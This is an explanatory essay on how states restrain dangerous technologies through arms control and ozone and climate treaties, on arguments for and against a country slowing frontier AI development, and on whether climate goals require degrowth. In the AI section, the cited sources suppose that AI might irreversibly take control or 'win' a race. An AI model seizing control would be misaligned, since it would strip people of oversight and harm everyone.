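# How states agree to restrain dangerous technologies, and the argument for slowing their own development

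## What it means for states to restrain a technology

A restraint agreement is a commitment among states, binding or not, to limit the development, production, testing, possession or use of a technology. Most examples concern weapons. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop adding launchers for nuclear missiles. Governments have also restrained ordinary industry, agreeing in 1987 to cut back the refrigerants and spray-can gases that destroy the ozone layer. Some researchers, company heads and politicians now want similar limits on advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

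States usually compete over military technology without any mutual limits, written or unwritten, according to Scharre and Lamberth's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), which reviews attempts at restraint from antiquity to the present. States most need limits when they are fighting or expect to fight, which is also when they trust each other least. Scharre and Lamberth judge an attempt by what states then do rather than by what they sign, and even the attempts they count as successes include some violations. The bans on chemical and biological weapons are among the best-kept restraints on record, but some states have broken both.

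### What states restrain, and in what form

States can restrain a technology at any stage from research to use in war. Joint limits on research, the earliest stage, are hard to find. The American Acheson-Lilienthal proposal of 1946 went a long way toward them but never took effect. According to BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, a compilation of scholarly excerpts, the plan would have given a United Nations authority control of the mining and refining of bomb materials, along with large laboratories to study both peaceful and military uses of atomic energy.

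Testing comes later and is easier to see. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop exploding nuclear weapons in the air, under water and in space, though they went on testing underground. Members of the 1997 landmine convention agreed to stop producing antipersonnel mines and to destroy the ones they held. Other agreements limit stocks but not production. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, limited deployed warheads. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is mainly meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more states. Five states keep theirs for the time being, and the other members promise not to acquire them in return for help with civilian nuclear power. Finally, states can restrain use alone. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited poison gas in war but left armies free to make and store it.

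Limiting a technology at the research stage restricts a great deal of harmless work along with the dangerous kind. If states limit only its use, they restrict almost no harmless work, but armies keep their stockpiles and can quickly start using the weapon again.

States also choose what form the limit takes. A ban forbids something outright, as states have done with lasers designed to blind people permanently. A cap allows it up to a set number, such as the 1,550 deployed strategic warheads that New START allowed each side. A phase-out reduces it to zero on a timetable, as the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, came to do with the most harmful gases. A moratorium halts it for a time, such as the ten-year break in building new battleships that the naval powers accepted in 1922. Under supplier controls, the countries that can make a thing agree not to export it. The United States and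 six allies set up the Missile Technology Control Regime on this principle in 1987.

Simple limits seem to last better than complicated ones. Scharre, in a book that BlueDot Impact excerpts, finds that complete bans have fared better than rules about how armies may use a weapon. He borrows his explanation from the bargaining theorist Thomas Schelling, who argued that both sides can settle on "no gas" without discussion, whereas "some gas" raises questions of how much, where and against whom. However, Scharre and Lamberth also note that most successful bans concern weapons that were not especially effective, so the pattern may partly reflect states banning weapons they can do without.

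One weakness of caps is that states spend the money on other weapons instead. The encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Arms Race* points out that after the 1922 limits on battleships, navies shifted resources to aircraft carriers, with large consequences for the war in the Pacific.

### No authority above the states

States have no authority above them like a city government, which can ban open fires and fine any household that lights one, whether or not the household agreed. A treaty generally binds only the governments that choose to join it. A government usually signs first to show that it intends to join, and later ratifies, often after a vote in parliament, to accept the obligations. The treaty enters into force once enough governments have ratified it. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. According to NTI, an American non-profit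 that works on nuclear and biological threats, 190 states have ratified it and four have signed but not ratified.

Leaving an agreement is usually legal too. Under New START, either side could withdraw on three months' notice if it decided for itself that "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its supreme interests, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019 because it judged that they no longer served its national security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026).

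A state that stays in an agreement but violates it faces no automatic penalty. The UN Security Council can order sanctions ranging from travel restrictions to a full embargo, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. *Arms Control and Arms Race* takes up a point the strategist Fred Iklé made famous, that even when inspectors catch a violation, someone still has to decide how to respond, and the response depends on which states are both able and willing to act.

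States mostly keep agreements when it suits them. Scharre attributes this restraint mainly to fear of retaliation. In the Second World War, Japan used chemical weapons against China, which had none, but neither Japan nor Germany used gas against enemies who could reply in kind. Because no world authority can compel states to comply, much of treaty design consists of trying to make an agreement self-enforcing, so that each member prefers to join and keep it.

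A state can also sign a treaty to gain an advantage over a rival. *The Purposes of Arms Control* separates three aims: to dismantle weapons and the interests behind them, to make a surprise attack less tempting, and to keep a rival at a disadvantage. One treaty can serve all three. The naval limits of the 1920s made war in the Pacific harder to start and also restricted Japan to six units of naval strength for every ten that the United States or Britain kept.

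### Terms from economics and game theory

An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. For example, a wood stove warms one household and sends smoke into the bedroom next door.

A *public good* is something that nobody can stop others from using, and that one person's use does not diminish. Street lighting is the usual example, and an intact ozone layer is a global one. Public goods tempt people to *free-ride*. A tenant who uses a shared kitchen but never helps clean it is free-riding, and so is a country that benefits from other countries' restraint without restraining itself.

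In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would gain from mutual restraint. Suppose two rival shops are deciding whether to open on Sundays. If both stay shut, customers come on other days and each shop makes $3,000 a week. If both open, they share the same customers, pay an extra day's wages and make $2,000 each. If only one opens, it takes trade from its rival and makes $4,000, while the rival makes $1,000. Each owner reasons that opening is better if the other shop is shut ($4,000 against $3,000) and also if it is open ($2,000 against $1,000). So both open, and each makes $1,000 a week less than if both had stayed shut.

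If Sunday trade were instead so thin that a shop opening alone made only $2,500, each owner would stay shut unless they feared the other was about to open. This is a *trust dilemma*, also called a stag hunt, in which each side prefers restraint if it expects the same from the other, and otherwise prefers to race. It looks like a prisoner's dilemma from outside, since the shops may end up open in both, but the remedies differ. Reassurance can be enough in a trust dilemma, while in a prisoner's dilemma somebody has to change the payoffs, for instance with a fine.

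The *security dilemma* is that the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe and prompt them to respond in kind. Similarly, a family that buys a heavier car to survive a crash makes crashes more dangerous for people in lighter cars, so the neighbours buy heavier cars too. Among states, the effect is worst with weapons suited to attack, because a neighbour cannot be sure what they are for. Some scholars doubt that this kind of fear explains much. In their view, which *Arms Control and Arms Race* also sets out, arms races result from hostility rather than cause it, and the states involved know they are seeking an advantage. If they are right, states will not end an arms race by reassuring each other.

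A *dual-use* technology has both civilian and military applications, or both harmless and dangerous ones. For example, a uranium enrichment plant can make fuel for a power station or, if it enriches the uranium further, the core of a bomb. Dual-use technology is harder to restrain because a ban also restricts civilian users and because a state that cheats can claim an innocent purpose.

### Frontier AI

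AI is unusually dual-use, and Scharre and Lamberth think a ban on all its military applications is probably infeasible, though limits on particular uses may be feasible. The proposals for slowing AI mostly concern *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Developers train these systems by running an enormous number of calculations over text, images and other data. *Compute* is the computing power used to train and run AI systems, often counted in operations (FLOP), and more of it has generally produced more capable systems. It comes from specialised chips, which the largest developers use by the tens of thousands or more. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced ones with machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Governments can hope to count or withhold chips because they are physical objects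 from a handful of suppliers, whereas ideas and software cross borders easily. The United States and China lead in frontier AI, so an agreement to slow it would need at least those two.

Scharre and Lamberth find that arms control gets easier as fewer states have to agree, and Washington and Moscow managed several treaties during the Cold War despite their hostility. But nuclear weapons are only a partial guide to AI. A study in BlueDot Impact's compilation points out that governments owned and paid for early nuclear technology, while private companies lead in AI and sell it around the world. It adds that expanding a nuclear arsenal brings little further value once a state can retaliate after any attack, and that AI has no obvious plateau of this kind.

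### Eight agreements

The agreements in the table differ in what they limit and how members check on one another. "Inspections" here means visits by outsiders. Under agreements without inspections, states rely on satellites, intelligence or each other's reports.

| Agreement | Date | What it limits or limited | Inspections | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1922 | Number and size of battleships | No | Ended in 1936, after Japan gave notice |
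| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | Spread of nuclear weapons | Yes, in states without nuclear weapons | In force; Iranian politicians are discussing withdrawal |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 | Development, production and stocks of biological weapons | No | In force; members are still negotiating over verification |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972 | US and Soviet defences against long-range missiles | No; satellites instead | Ended in 2002, when the United States withdrew |
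| Montreal Protocol | 1987 | Production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals | No; states report their own figures | In force |
| INF Treaty | 1987 | US and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Yes | Ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew |
| New START | 2010 | US and Russian deployed nuclear warheads, missiles and bombers | Yes, up to 18 a year | Expired on February 5, 2026 |
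| Paris Agreement | 2015 | Greenhouse gas emissions, through targets that each country sets | No; experts review national reports | In force; the United States left in January 2026 |

The nuclear entries have changed most in the past year. Russia offered to keep observing New START's central limits informally after the treaty expired. The United States did not reply, and the expiry left the two largest nuclear powers with no legally binding limits on their deployed strategic weapons, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026). On November 19 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement contained no steps toward limits on arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

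The NPT is still in force but under strain. Its review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, although members voiced general support for the treaty throughout, according to Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Iran had not left the treaty by late November, when the chairman of its parliament's national security committee said parliament would quickly pass a withdrawal law once the country's leadership decided on one (Parlamentskaya Gazeta, *Fars*, 2026). The members of the Biological Weapons Convention have a last working session scheduled for December 7 to 11 to finish recommendations on verification and six other subjects. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* describes several issues as unresolved after the August round, with the sharpest disagreement over controls on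 transfers of biological materials and know-how.

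## The argument that a country should slow its own development

A government can also slow a dangerous technology inside its own borders, with or without a treaty. The case for doing so has five premises:

1. The technology carries a risk of disaster that would fall on everyone, including people who had no part in developing it.
2. Knowledge of how to make the technology safe improves with time, so the risk is smaller if it arrives later.
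3. Competition pushes each country to go faster than it would choose to go alone.
4. A country that slows down does not merely hand the field to someone else.
5. The benefits it gives up by waiting are smaller than the harm it avoids.

Most recent writing applies the argument to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field, but the same argument can be made about an engineered virus or a new kind of bomb. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) notes that people who fear a world-destroying machine often plan to build a safer one first. She thinks trying not to build the dangerous one is an obvious enough option to deserve at least some consideration.

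### What a delay has to achieve

A delay is worthwhile if:

**fall in risk × value at stake > years of delay × benefit lost per year**

Suppose that one year of the technology's benefits equals 2% of the value of everything the disaster would destroy. A one-year delay is then worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of disaster by more than two percentage points, for instance from 10% to below 8%. A five-year delay must cut the risk by more than ten points, which is impossible if it starts at 10%.

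Whether a delay meets the condition depends on how much it reduces the risk, and only indirectly on how high the risk is. If a technology has a 50% chance of causing disaster and no amount of research will change that, there may be good reason never to build it, but there is no reason to build it three years late. A 5% risk that researchers could halve in a year justifies waiting a year. Researchers also tend to solve the easier problems first, so the first year of a delay may meet the condition even if the fourth does not.

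### Whether time makes the technology safer

Nobody can measure the risk from a technology that does not exist yet. *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. These are guesses, and even careful calculations can go wrong. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, by the philosopher Bostrom, describes the American Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, in which scientists expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. An earlier calculation, that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, was right. Since estimates can be wrong in either direction, uncertainty alone is not a reason to go ahead. But it does make the calculation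 less reliable, because the condition also requires an estimate of how quickly research would reduce the risk.

Safety researchers may also need the newest systems to make progress. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that they can study only weaker predecessors until an advanced system exists, and that once it exists they can also test it directly and use it in their work. He expects weeks or months of very rapid safety progress at first, then perhaps a year of fast progress, then diminishing returns. He therefore suggests that developers move quickly until they have built the system, then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely.

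This objection counts against pausing early but supports pausing late. *How to pace the US frontier*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in August 2026, also puts the most value on time gained late, when going too fast is most dangerous and more capable AI can help with safety research. But a late pause works only if somebody recognises when to stop and is able to do so. Bostrom concedes that safety tests are of little use unless decision-makers are willing to change their plans in response to the results.

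Another worry is that progress will surge when a pause ends. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, developers could then make several years' progress at once, and society would have had no chance to adjust to the steps in between. Any risk this adds must be subtracted from the reduction in risk that the pause achieved. The problem is smaller if the pause also covers hardware. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a 2026 blog post, proposes that the United States and China limit how much data-centre capacity they add, which would leave fewer unused chips when the pause ends. This limit would not stop people from finding better algorithms. AI Futures Project admits that under its simplest proposal, a halt to training, companies could stockpile data and would keep making their existing models more efficient.

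### Competition, and rivals who carry on

Bostrom illustrates the pressure of competition with a variation on the atmosphere calculation. Suppose that physicists in the 1940s had been left with a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would destroy all life, and had needed ten more years to find out whether it would. The leaders of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, would presumably have wanted everyone to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not. Like the two shops that both open on Sundays, two countries can both prefer a slower pace and still fail to choose it. Competition does not always fully explain why development continues, though. Many of the project's scientists had justified their work by the danger of a German bomb, and they carried on after Germany was defeated.

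The main objection to slowing down alone is that a rival may carry on and get there first. Suppose a one-year delay would cut the risk of disaster from 20% to 15% if everyone waited, and a year's benefits are worth 2% of the value at stake. The delay would then be clearly worthwhile. But if there is a 60% chance that a rival gets there first at the original 20% risk, the expected risk is 18% and the delay only breaks even. If the rival is also more careless and runs a 25% risk, the expected risk rises to 21%, which is higher than if the country had not slowed down.

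However, a country that is ahead can pause and use up some of its lead without falling behind. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no regulator or inspectors and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But the lead may be short. In early 2026, he put the gap between the leading AI developers at a few months at most.

Slowing the leader can also slow the followers. AI Futures Project says Chinese companies learn from American models by training on their outputs, and may steal the models or the algorithms behind them. Less capable American models would give them less to copy. In the group's worked example, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes control, and American regulation alone reduces this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Counting each year of delay as a 2% loss, a fall of 35 points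 would justify a delay of up to 17 years. But the group says it is highly uncertain and offers the figures only as an illustration.

When the leading country slows down, a capable rival with its own programme loses some time too, but probably not many years. Spies in the Manhattan Project helped the Soviet Union build its atomic bomb, but according to Bostrom the Soviet programme would have succeeded within another year or two without them.

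In *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, Grace (2023) questions how much a country would lose by falling behind. She argues that one side can win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of a race to build superintelligence may be the AI itself. If so, a country loses little by letting a rival reach disaster first, but it also gains little, because the disaster still happens. Her argument is therefore a better reason for both sides to stop than for one to slow down alone, and it will persuade only governments that already think the risk is high.

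### The lives and growth a delay would cost

About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might be able to cure most of what kills them. Bostrom therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. His simplest model assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if AI could keep their risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching it raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If AI would add only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold drops to 33%. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban, could accept this arithmetic and still refuse to launch, because they think disaster is almost certain.

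Bostrom then allows for waiting. Let *p* be the risk if the launch happens today, *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it, *m₀* the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40) and *m₁* the rate with it (1/1,400). The wait that gives people the longest expected lives is:

***t* = (1/*r*) × ln [ *p*(*m₀* + *r*) / (*m₀* − *m₁*) ]**

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero. The table applies the formula to three levels of risk. The percentages along the top are shares of the remaining risk, so a 20% risk that falls by 10% in a year becomes 18%.

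| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

The best wait is longest when safety research moves at an intermediate speed. If research is very slow, waiting achieves too little to be worthwhile, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. The best wait usually gets longer if people value the near future more than the distant future, and it gets shorter if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer.

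The model probably exaggerates the harm of a short delay. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, regardless of age. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or less than 1% of the world's population. At that rate, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by about one percentage point or slightly less.

The model also treats a 50% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of half of all people, and it leaves out future generations. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects to that omission. He adds that most people would not accept a large risk of dying soon in exchange for a thousand-year life, and that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom acknowledges that he counts only people alive now, and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

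If future generations do count, a year's benefits are a tiny fraction of the value at stake, and almost any delay that reduced the risk of extinction would pass the test. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, object that this argument would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today and so cannot guide a democratic government. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

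The conclusion is different when the benefit is economic growth rather than medicine. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) imagines AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. Based on the value Americans put on their lives, a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. The risk from another year of AI therefore costs 6% of consumption (1% × 6), which is less than the 10% gain, so the AI is worth using. If the yearly risk is 2%, the cost is 12%, and people should stop using it at once.

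People also value their lives more as they get richer, so even at a 1% risk they should eventually stop. When they should stop depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. If each doubling of income improves life by the same amount, Jones finds that people should run the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra income loses its value faster, as is also commonly assumed, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and would have taken a 4% risk. In that case even infinite wealth would not justify a large gamble, because money can improve a life only so much.

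Jones finds an important exception for AI that helps people live longer. Both he and Bostrom accept large risks mainly for the sake of longer lives, so their case depends heavily on whether only superintelligence could provide them. Bostrom notes that people could wait much longer for superintelligence if effective anti-ageing treatments looked likely to arrive without it. The economic loss from slowing down may also be smaller than it looks. Continuations argues that businesses are years away from absorbing what current models can do, in which case slowing development of the most advanced models would cost them little for now.

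### When a state counts only its own citizens

A state that ignores foreigners may need a much larger fall in risk before it will wait. Suppose the value at stake for the whole world is 100 units and a year's benefits are 2 units. A country with 5% of the world's people has 5 units at stake. If the benefits spread evenly, it receives 0.1 units a year, or 2% of its stake, so the threshold stays at two percentage points. But if its companies and government capture a quarter of the benefits, it receives 0.5 units, and a one-year delay has to cut the risk by more than ten percentage points. The threshold rises because the country gets 25% of the benefits but has only 5% of the people at risk.

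Even so, a selfish state can have a strong interest in caution. Jones notes that American agencies value a life at around $10 million when they write safety rules. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). A one-year delay that cut the risk by one percentage point would be worthwhile unless the lost benefits exceeded $100,000 per American.

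Jones asks how much to spend on reducing the risk, assuming that AI development goes ahead. In his model, the best amount is 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade if the risk is 1% and spending could halve it, or 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. His estimates leave out the benefits to foreigners and future generations. They also assume that spending is effective, and the best amount can be zero when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

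### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Some technologies may be so dangerous that no temporary delay would be enough. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not then have kept the method secret for long, or removed the materials from every home. He thinks people were lucky that nuclear bombs turned out to be hard to make.

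The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world is governed very differently. Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of half of world GDP for more than a decade. At present, states cannot reliably stop every individual from doing something terrible, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few want destruction for its own sake. But a black ball, Bostrom's term for a technology that brings about such devastation, could do so even if nobody wanted destruction. It could be a weapon that gives an advantage to whichever state strikes first, or a profitable activity that is harmless until billions of people take it up.

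Bostrom sees little hope in changing what people want or in stopping technology altogether, which would be nearly impossible and itself a catastrophe. The remaining options are much stronger policing within states and much stronger global government. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a device around the neck that sends video and sound to AI for analysis. At $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of world GDP. He regards the hypothesis as an open question and acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative.

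In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) sets out a rough opposite of that hypothesis, the "Friendly World Hypothesis". It holds that technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if the world is governed much as it is now. Nielsen does not claim to know which hypothesis is true. He looks for ways to make safety profitable within a liberal society, such as taxing AI companies for the harm they cause.

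Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that inventions are not random draws. He thinks researchers could map which technologies lead to which others, identify the dangerous ones early and avoid developing them. He also argues that totalitarian rule radicalises people, so heavy surveillance could create more of the people it is meant to catch. His main illustration, a character in a novel, is weak evidence for a general effect. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an online essay, replies that few people want a global catastrophe. That reduces the risk if causing one would take many such people, but not if one person is enough or if the danger comes from states acting on ordinary motives.

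The danger of giving enforcers too much power therefore depends on the technology. A government would have to watch everyone to prevent bombs that can be made at a kitchen table, but it can restrain a technology that needs huge factories or data centres by watching those buildings. This would work less well if a pause lasted so long that dangerous AI could run on home computers, which Bostrom lists among the ways a pause could go wrong. He also warns that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban, especially under a global agreement that left nowhere for development to continue.

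### The claim that whatever can be invented will be

If every possible technology will be invented sooner or later, restraint may look pointless. *Differential Technology Development* discusses a version of this claim, the technology completion conjecture, which holds that people will eventually obtain every important capability technology could give them unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. For example, Charles Babbage designed a mechanical computer in the 19th century, and engineers had built most of it by 1991.

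The Technium's *The Futility of Prohibition* found about 40 large-scale bans on technologies over the past 1,000 years. Few lasted much longer than the time a technology normally lasts before something newer replaces it, and bans that began more recently tended to be shorter. The article concludes that a ban can postpone a technology but cannot eliminate it. However, its chart of how long bans last includes only those that have ended, so recent bans can appear only if they were short. This would produce at least part of the trend toward shorter bans.

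Even if he is right, the case for delay requires only that a technology can be postponed. Bostrom similarly argues that even if every technology is bound to arrive, it still matters when and in what order. He recommends slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up those that protect against them, which is called differential technology development. For instance, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, which could make bombs easier to build, and encourage better ways of detecting disease outbreaks. Sandberg imagines a history in which people had vaccines before they began crossing oceans, which could have prevented the epidemics that devastated the Americas.

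Past bans have also worked better for some technologies than for others. Sandberg finds that none has been completely effective, but that they can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail under the opposite conditions. American attempts to restrict the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s failed largely because software is easy to copy. Frontier AI's dependence on large, visible data centres favours restraint, but many companies and governments want the technology badly, and no single authority can decide for all of them.

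## Whether protecting the climate requires slower economic growth

Some researchers apply the argument for slowing down to the whole economy. Growth usually means using more energy, most energy still comes from coal, oil and gas, and burning them releases the carbon dioxide (CO2) that warms the planet. These researchers conclude that rich countries should stop trying to grow. Their opponents favour *green growth*, in which an economy keeps growing while its emissions fall. The two sides disagree mainly about whether emissions can fall fast enough in a growing economy, because clean technology replaces dirty technology only gradually.

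### The Kaya identity

The Japanese energy economist Yoichi Kaya split emissions into four factors. The IPCC, the United Nations panel that reviews climate research, uses his equation in this form:

**CO2 emissions = population × (GDP ÷ population) × (energy ÷ GDP) × (CO2 ÷ energy)**

The equation is true by definition, since everything on the right cancels out except CO2. It is useful because the yearly percentage changes in the four factors roughly add up to the percentage change in emissions. Between 2010 and 2019, according to the IPCC, rising income per head increased CO2 from fossil fuels by 2.3% a year, and population growth increased it by 1.2%. But energy use per unit of GDP fell by 2% a year and carbon released per unit of energy fell by 0.3%, so emissions grew by about 1.2% a year.

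The last two factors together give the carbon emitted per unit of output. When this falls, economists say emissions are *decoupling* from growth. Decoupling is relative if emissions still rise, but more slowly than GDP, and absolute if emissions fall while GDP grows.

Suppose emissions must fall by 7% a year while the economy grows by 2%. Emissions per unit of output must then fall by roughly 9% a year (0.93 ÷ 1.02 ≈ 0.91). Without growth, they would have to fall by 7%, and if the economy shrank by 2% a year, by about 5%.

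The same calculation gives a rough estimate of what ending growth would achieve worldwide. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) now regards a temporary rise above 1.5°C of warming as unavoidable. To keep it as small as possible, emissions would have to fall by about 5.7% a year, according to Kizhakedath (2026), in *UNEP Emissions Gap Report 2026*. If the world economy keeps growing at the 3.5% a year of the 2010s, carbon emissions per unit of output must fall by about 9% a year, compared with about 2.3% a year in that decade. Ending growth everywhere would lower the required fall to 5.7%, which closes about half of the gap. Average incomes would then fall as population grew, in poor countries as well as rich ones.

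This calculation assumes that growth does not affect the other factors. The blog post *the global kaya identity* (2014) warns against reading the equation as causal. If energy use per unit of GDP falls because people are getting richer, a 1% rise in income adds less than 1% to emissions, and ending growth would cut emissions by less than the calculation implies. For example, a growing company may replace an old furnace sooner than a struggling company would.

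### The case for ending growth in rich countries

*Degrowth* is a planned reduction in production and consumption in rich countries, aimed at whatever uses the most energy and materials. Many of its supporters now prefer the broader term *post-growth*. *Post-growth*, a 2025 review by Kallis, Hickel, O'Neill and six colleagues, describes the central idea as replacing the goal of increasing GDP with the goal of improving people's lives within environmental limits.

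Unlike a recession, a planned reduction would shrink only chosen parts of the economy. In *Is green growth happening?*, Vogel and Hickel (2023) propose cutting back on sport utility vehicles, air travel, fast fashion, mansions and industrial meat, while expanding public transport, home insulation and public services. Shorter working hours and a public job guarantee would keep people employed. Poor countries' economies would keep growing.

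Supporters of slower growth argue that it would let countries switch to clean power sooner. A growing economy has to build clean power for new demand as well as replace its old power stations, with a limited number of factories and trained workers. If people use less energy, there is less to replace. Vogel and Hickel cite a scenario in which 30 European countries cut their energy use by 55% by 2050, with about half the reduction coming from lower consumption rather than better technology. Supporters also argue that people would lose little that matters. In *50 years after the limits to growth report*, Kallis and Hickel say new data suggest that everyone could have a decent standard of living with a fraction of what the world now produces.

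However, no rich country has deliberately given up growth, so the evidence comes mostly from models. Kallis and Hickel say that giving up growth leads to better results in these models only under certain conditions. Governments currently depend on growth to pay for pensions and service their debts. Vogel and Hickel acknowledge that even a short fall in GDP can cause profound hardship in today's economies, which is why they want new welfare policies alongside the cuts. A government would therefore have to rebuild its welfare system while shrinking some of its largest industries.

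The Covid-19 pandemic gives some idea of how an unplanned economic contraction affects emissions. The IPCC reports that CO2 emissions from fossil fuels and industry fell by 5.8% in 2020, about as much as UNEP's path requires every year, but had rebounded by the end of December. The same power stations and cars were still there, so emissions rose again when people went back to work.

### Whether growth can continue while emissions fall

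Many countries have already cut emissions while growing. The United Kingdom, for example, has a much larger economy than in 1990 and lower emissions, according to Our World in Data. Moving factories abroad cannot explain the whole decline in rich countries, because their *consumption-based* emissions, which include the carbon released in making a country's imports and exclude that of its exports, have also fallen. The IPCC finds that by this measure, emissions in developed countries peaked at 15 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2007 and fell to about 13 billion by 2018.

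Researchers disagree about how many countries have decoupled economic growth from emissions, partly because they use different tests. The Breakthrough Institute, an American research group that favours technological solutions, looked at countries with more than a million people. *World economies' progress in decoupling from CO2 emissions* (Freire González, Padilla Rosa and Raymond-Bara, 2024) examined the statistical link between income and emissions per head over almost two centuries. The newest of the four counts below, from December 2025, is by the Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit, a British think tank. Green's *92% of the global economy is decoupling emissions from growth* summarises it.

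| Study | Countries examined | Period | Countries that decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough Institute | Those with over a million people | 2005–2019 | 32 |
| Vogel and Hickel | 36 high-income countries | 2013–2019 | 11 |
| Freire González and colleagues | 164 | Various, 1822–2018 | 49 |
| Green | 113 | 2015–2023 | 43 |

Vogel and Hickel's count is the lowest partly because they considered only rich countries and required GDP to grow every year. The 92% in Green's title is the share of world GDP produced in countries with either kind of decoupling, including China and India, where emissions were still rising. Countries with absolute decoupling produced only about 46%.

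These counts also include countries whose emissions fell only slightly. Vogel and Hickel therefore asked whether the cuts were fast enough. A *carbon budget* is the total CO2 that people can still emit before warming passes a given limit. Vogel and Hickel divided the budget for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C among countries by population, then calculated how quickly each would have to cut emissions to stay within its share. The 11 countries they studied had cut emissions by an average of 1.6% a year, but needed to be cutting them by 30% a year by 2025. At the old pace, they would take an average of 223 years to cut emissions by 95%. Even with a limit of 1.7°C, they would have had to cut emissions more than eight times as fast as before by 2025.

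This is strong evidence that rich countries are cutting emissions too slowly, but weaker evidence that growth is the reason. Vogel and Hickel calculate that the United Kingdom, which came closest to its target, needed to cut emissions by 16% a year by 2025. With continued growth, carbon per unit of output would have to fall by 17.4% a year. Ending growth would have lowered that only to 16%, still about three times the 5.3% the country had previously managed.

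Vogel and Hickel expect specific limits on energy-intensive consumption to reduce emissions. They do not propose cutting GDP for this purpose, and say that post-growth researchers explicitly reject the idea. A government could adopt many of the limits, such as a heavy tax on flights, without giving up growth as a goal.

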